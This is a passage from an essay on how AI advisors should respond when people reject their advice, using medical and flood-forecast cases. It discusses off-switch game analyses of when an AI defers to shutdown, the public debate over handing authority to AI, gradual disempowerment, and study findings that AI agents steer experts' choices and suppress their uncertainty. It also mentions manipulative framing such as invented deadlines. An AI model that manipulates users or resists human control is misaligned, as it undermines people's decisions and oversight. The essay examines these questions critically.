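Hospitals and other organisations should set up the escalation channel before they need it. *Subtle Incapacitation Of Pilots* (Besco, 1990) argues that crews cannot improvise during an emergency and need to rehearse each step. An organisation using an AI advisor should likewise decide which refusals of its advice are reported to whom, and tell users. AI companies' rules against unauthorised reports to outsiders allow this, and it would work much like the agreed triggers for flood aid.

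The person who receives an escalated case may side with the decision maker. The American Hospital Association reminds staff that a colleague may have a good reason for what looks like a mistake, and that the person raising a concern may be wrong.

### Reframing without manipulation

Sometimes people reject good advice because of how the advisor presented it. The message may have been too long, or it may have told a doctor which drug to avoid without suggesting an alternative. Reframing the advice is the natural response, since it takes little effort from the user and leaves the decision with her. But an advisor that can present its advice in many ways may pick whichever one gets people to agree, whether or not the advice is right.

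A useful test is whether the advisor could reveal its method without losing the effect. It could tell a doctor, "I'm suggesting a different antibiotic because you said the usual one was out of stock", and the suggestion would be just as helpful. Comparing a doctor's prescribing with that of colleagues also passes if the figures are true, since the doctors in the antibiotic trial could see how the emails were meant to influence them. Inventing a deadline to hurry the user fails the test, because the user would no longer feel hurried once the advisor admitted making it up.

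Choosing between true statements is a harder case. "Ninety per cent of patients survive this operation" and "one patient in ten dies" describe the same risk but affect people differently. An advisor that gave only the first to win a patient's agreement could hardly admit that it left out the second because it might have put the patient off, so it should give both.

The test can miss pressure that works even when the advisor discloses it. A model could announce that it was about to overwhelm the user with factual claims, and they might persuade her anyway. So the advisor should also ask whether the method would work equally well for wrong advice. Flattery and a large volume of claims would, but showing a doctor the test result behind a warning would not, because she could see if it didn't support the warning.

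Reframing suits cases where the user didn't understand the advice, couldn't act on it or wasn't given a reason for it. If the user understood the advice and disagreed, rewording it only repeats it.

### Accepting an informed refusal

Doctors have long had to accept refusals they think are mistaken. In many countries, an adult capable of making the decision may refuse treatment, even if she will probably die without it. She bears the consequences, and she knows better than the doctor what she is willing to go through.

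The refusal should be informed, however. Rena Truman declined smear tests for cervical cancer over several years, at least once because of the cost, and died of the disease in 1970, aged 30. Her doctor had recommended the test but hadn't explained the danger of not having it. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), the California Supreme Court ruled that doctors have a duty to explain the risks of refusing.

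A refusal can be valid even when it seems unwise. In the 1993 English case *Re C*, a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia refused amputation of his gangrenous foot. A surgeon had put his chance of surviving without the operation at about 15%. The judge upheld the refusal because the man understood and believed the information and could weigh it. By then he was out of immediate danger, after agreeing to less drastic surgery. His survival doesn't show the surgeon's estimate was wrong, since some patients with a 15% chance survive.

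Doctors who accept a refusal can still do a lot for the patient. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, so surgeons treat anaemia before operating and limit blood loss. Pattakos and colleagues (2012) compared 322 Witnesses who had heart surgery at the Cleveland Clinic with similar patients who received transfusions. After a year, 95% of the Witnesses were alive, compared with 89% of the others. The comparison is probably biased in the Witnesses' favour, because surgeons may have turned away the Witnesses at highest risk, and patients who need transfusions have often bled more. But it does show that patients can do well after refusing standard care if their doctors plan for it.

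An AI advisor should accept a refusal when the person understands the risk and will bear most of it herself, and then help her carry out the decision as safely as possible. If it judges that helping would be wrong, it should openly decline to help. When advisors accept refusals, some people will come to harm that the advice would have prevented.

The advisor can accept one decision and still speak up about the next. Besco quotes a rule that American Airlines had used for more than 25 years. It lets the captain disregard the first officer's advice but holds the first officer responsible for offering it, however often the captain ignores it. The captain therefore can't order the first officer to keep quiet. A hospital could similarly let doctors reject any warning but not let them switch off warnings about fatal doses.

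### Authority against welfare

People who put the decision maker's authority first argue that she is accountable for the result, may know things the advisor doesn't and has a right to run her own affairs. Those who put welfare first are more concerned about the person who suffers if she is wrong, since a doctor's independence does not help a patient who bleeds after the doctor ignores a correct warning.

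*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) offers an argument for deferring to people that rests only on welfare. A robot can act, switch itself off or let a human decide whether it acts. If the action's value to the human is *u*, and switching off is worth 0, then

value of acting = E[*u*]
value of letting a perfectly rational human decide = E[max(*u*, 0)]

E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The second value is never lower than the first, because the human allows the action when it helps and stops it when it would do harm. So a robot that is unsure what the human wants can gain from letting her switch it off.

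*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers the case where a robot can't always trust the human to be rational. The first user in the 80% example, who accepts 70% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, shows how much this matters. Suppose following right advice is worth 10 points to the person affected.

| | Advisor imposes its advice | User decides |
|---|---|---|
| Following wrong advice costs 10 points | 6.0 | 5.2 |
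| Following wrong advice costs 30 points | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Following wrong advice costs 10 points, but the advisor is right only 70% of the time | 4.0 | 4.3 |

The first row supports the welfare view, since the user rejects so much good advice that people would do better if the advisor overruled her. But letting her decide is better if wrong advice is especially harmful, or if the advisor is right 10 percentage points less often than it estimates. An advisor can't detect its overconfidence from its confidence alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the human is only partly rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

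Defenders of the welfare view can reply that an advisor's accuracy is measurable. If thousands of reviewed cases show that it is right 80% of the time, the third row no longer applies. Defenders of authority can answer that points leave out some of what people care about. A patient may want to make her own decision even if someone else would make a better one, and citizens may care that they can vote out a minister but have no such power over a model.

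This dispute became public in November 2026. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters argue that once an AI prevents disasters better than anyone else can, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare handing over control to letting cars drive themselves once they are safer than human drivers.

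Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, rejected any "handover" of society to AI. Dean Ball of OpenAI had already criticised the idea in a lecture he later published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry accept such a future because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good.

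Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. It had quoted him as wanting to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but also as saying that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei accuses rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

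Amodei's distinction works for cars and parliaments, but a doctor's decision about a patient falls somewhere in between. Calculating a dose has an agreed measure of success, while whether a frail man should have an operation also depends on what he wants from the time he has left.

The two views conflict less when the advisor can turn to another person. A doctor's authority over a patient comes from the patient and the hospital, and both can limit it. An advisor that takes a serious warning to a pharmacist the hospital has chosen for this protects the patient without making the decision itself. When people decide about their own lives, nobody else has a comparable claim to overrule them, and the advisor should accept their decision.

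### One model, millions of users

A stubborn human consultant affects a few hundred patients a year, but the way a model responds to rejected advice affects everyone who uses it. Suppose users reject a model's advice a million times a year, and the advice is right in 60% of those cases. If the model argues every time, and users change their minds in a third of cases whether or not the advice is right, it will correct 200,000 mistakes and reverse about 133,000 good decisions. The developer has to judge the policy by its effects across all users, because a rule that seems sensible for one patient can still do a lot of damage.

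Doctors' errors also stop being independent when they follow the same model. If two doctors each miss a certain diagnosis 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both will miss it in only 1% of cases. If both simply follow a model that misses it 10% of the time, both will miss it in 10% of cases. So asking another copy of the model for a second opinion is a poor form of escalation.

People may also become less likely to notice that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions chosen because the AI got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with AI available almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Paying people for accuracy and penalising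 errors reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Because of how the questions were chosen, the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

A model can also steer decisions that have no single right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report a trial in which 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect analysed data with an AI agent and made a policy recommendation. At four points where two methods were defensible, a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The specialists chose the agent's method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. More than half felt the recommendation was more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices.

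With one specialist, that might not matter much, because both methods were reasonable. If a whole profession used the same agent, its preference could become standard practice without anyone having chosen it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps like this, without a sudden takeover. When the evidence supports two options, an advisor should therefore present both and say which one it tends to favour.

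One advantage of scale is that developers can see patterns in refusals. A single clinician's refusal is weak evidence, but if hundreds in one region reject the same drug and say they can't get it, the developer can correct the advice for all of them.

### A dismissed warning and a shelved forecast

Suppose a doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who takes warfarin, and the hospital's AI assistant warns her that the combination could make him bleed. She dismisses the warning, although it is correct and another antibiotic would treat his infection equally well.

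The assistant asks the prescriber why she prefers this drug, and she replies that the patient took it last year without trouble. The assistant should reframe the warning by pointing out that he had not yet started warfarin then, and by naming the other antibiotic. If she had closed the warning within a second, the assistant could have repeated it once instead. It would also have reason to raise the subject again if a blood test that afternoon showed that his blood was clotting too slowly.

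If the test result is dangerous and the next dose is due that evening, the assistant should escalate by messaging the ward pharmacist and telling the doctor it has done so. It shouldn't block the order, because the patient may need an antibiotic that night. If the risk is moderate, and the doctor has discussed it with the patient and he would rather stay on a drug he knows, the assistant should accept the decision. It can suggest an earlier clotting test and help write instructions on which signs of bleeding to watch for.

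A minister's inaction is harder to interpret. Suppose that, before a flood, an AI system gives a 40% chance of severe flooding within ten days and recommends sending cash to households along the river. The minister doesn't act, and it isn't clear whether she doubted the forecast, lacked the money or never read it. In a busy ministry, she quite likely never read it, so the system should resend a short version through her office, and send an update if new rainfall data raise the chance to 60%.

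If she has read it but sees no use for a probability, the system can reframe it around her decision. It could ask how high the chance would have to be for her to act, or suggest a cheaper step, such as moving food supplies closer to the river. She might agree to that at a 40% chance even if she wouldn't send cash.

Escalation is the hardest choice here. The harm would be grave and would fall on people who had no say, but the system is accountable to nobody, unlike the minister, who answers to parliament. It shouldn't leak the forecast to journalists or the opposition. The government could decide before the rainy season that any forecast above 50% goes to its disaster committee as well as to the minister. The system could then send it there without going behind her back.

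The minister may also have weighed the forecast properly and decided that a cholera outbreak elsewhere needs the money more. The system should then accept her decision and help plan evacuations with the staff and boats she has. If she later asks it to write a statement saying that nobody warned her, it should openly decline.
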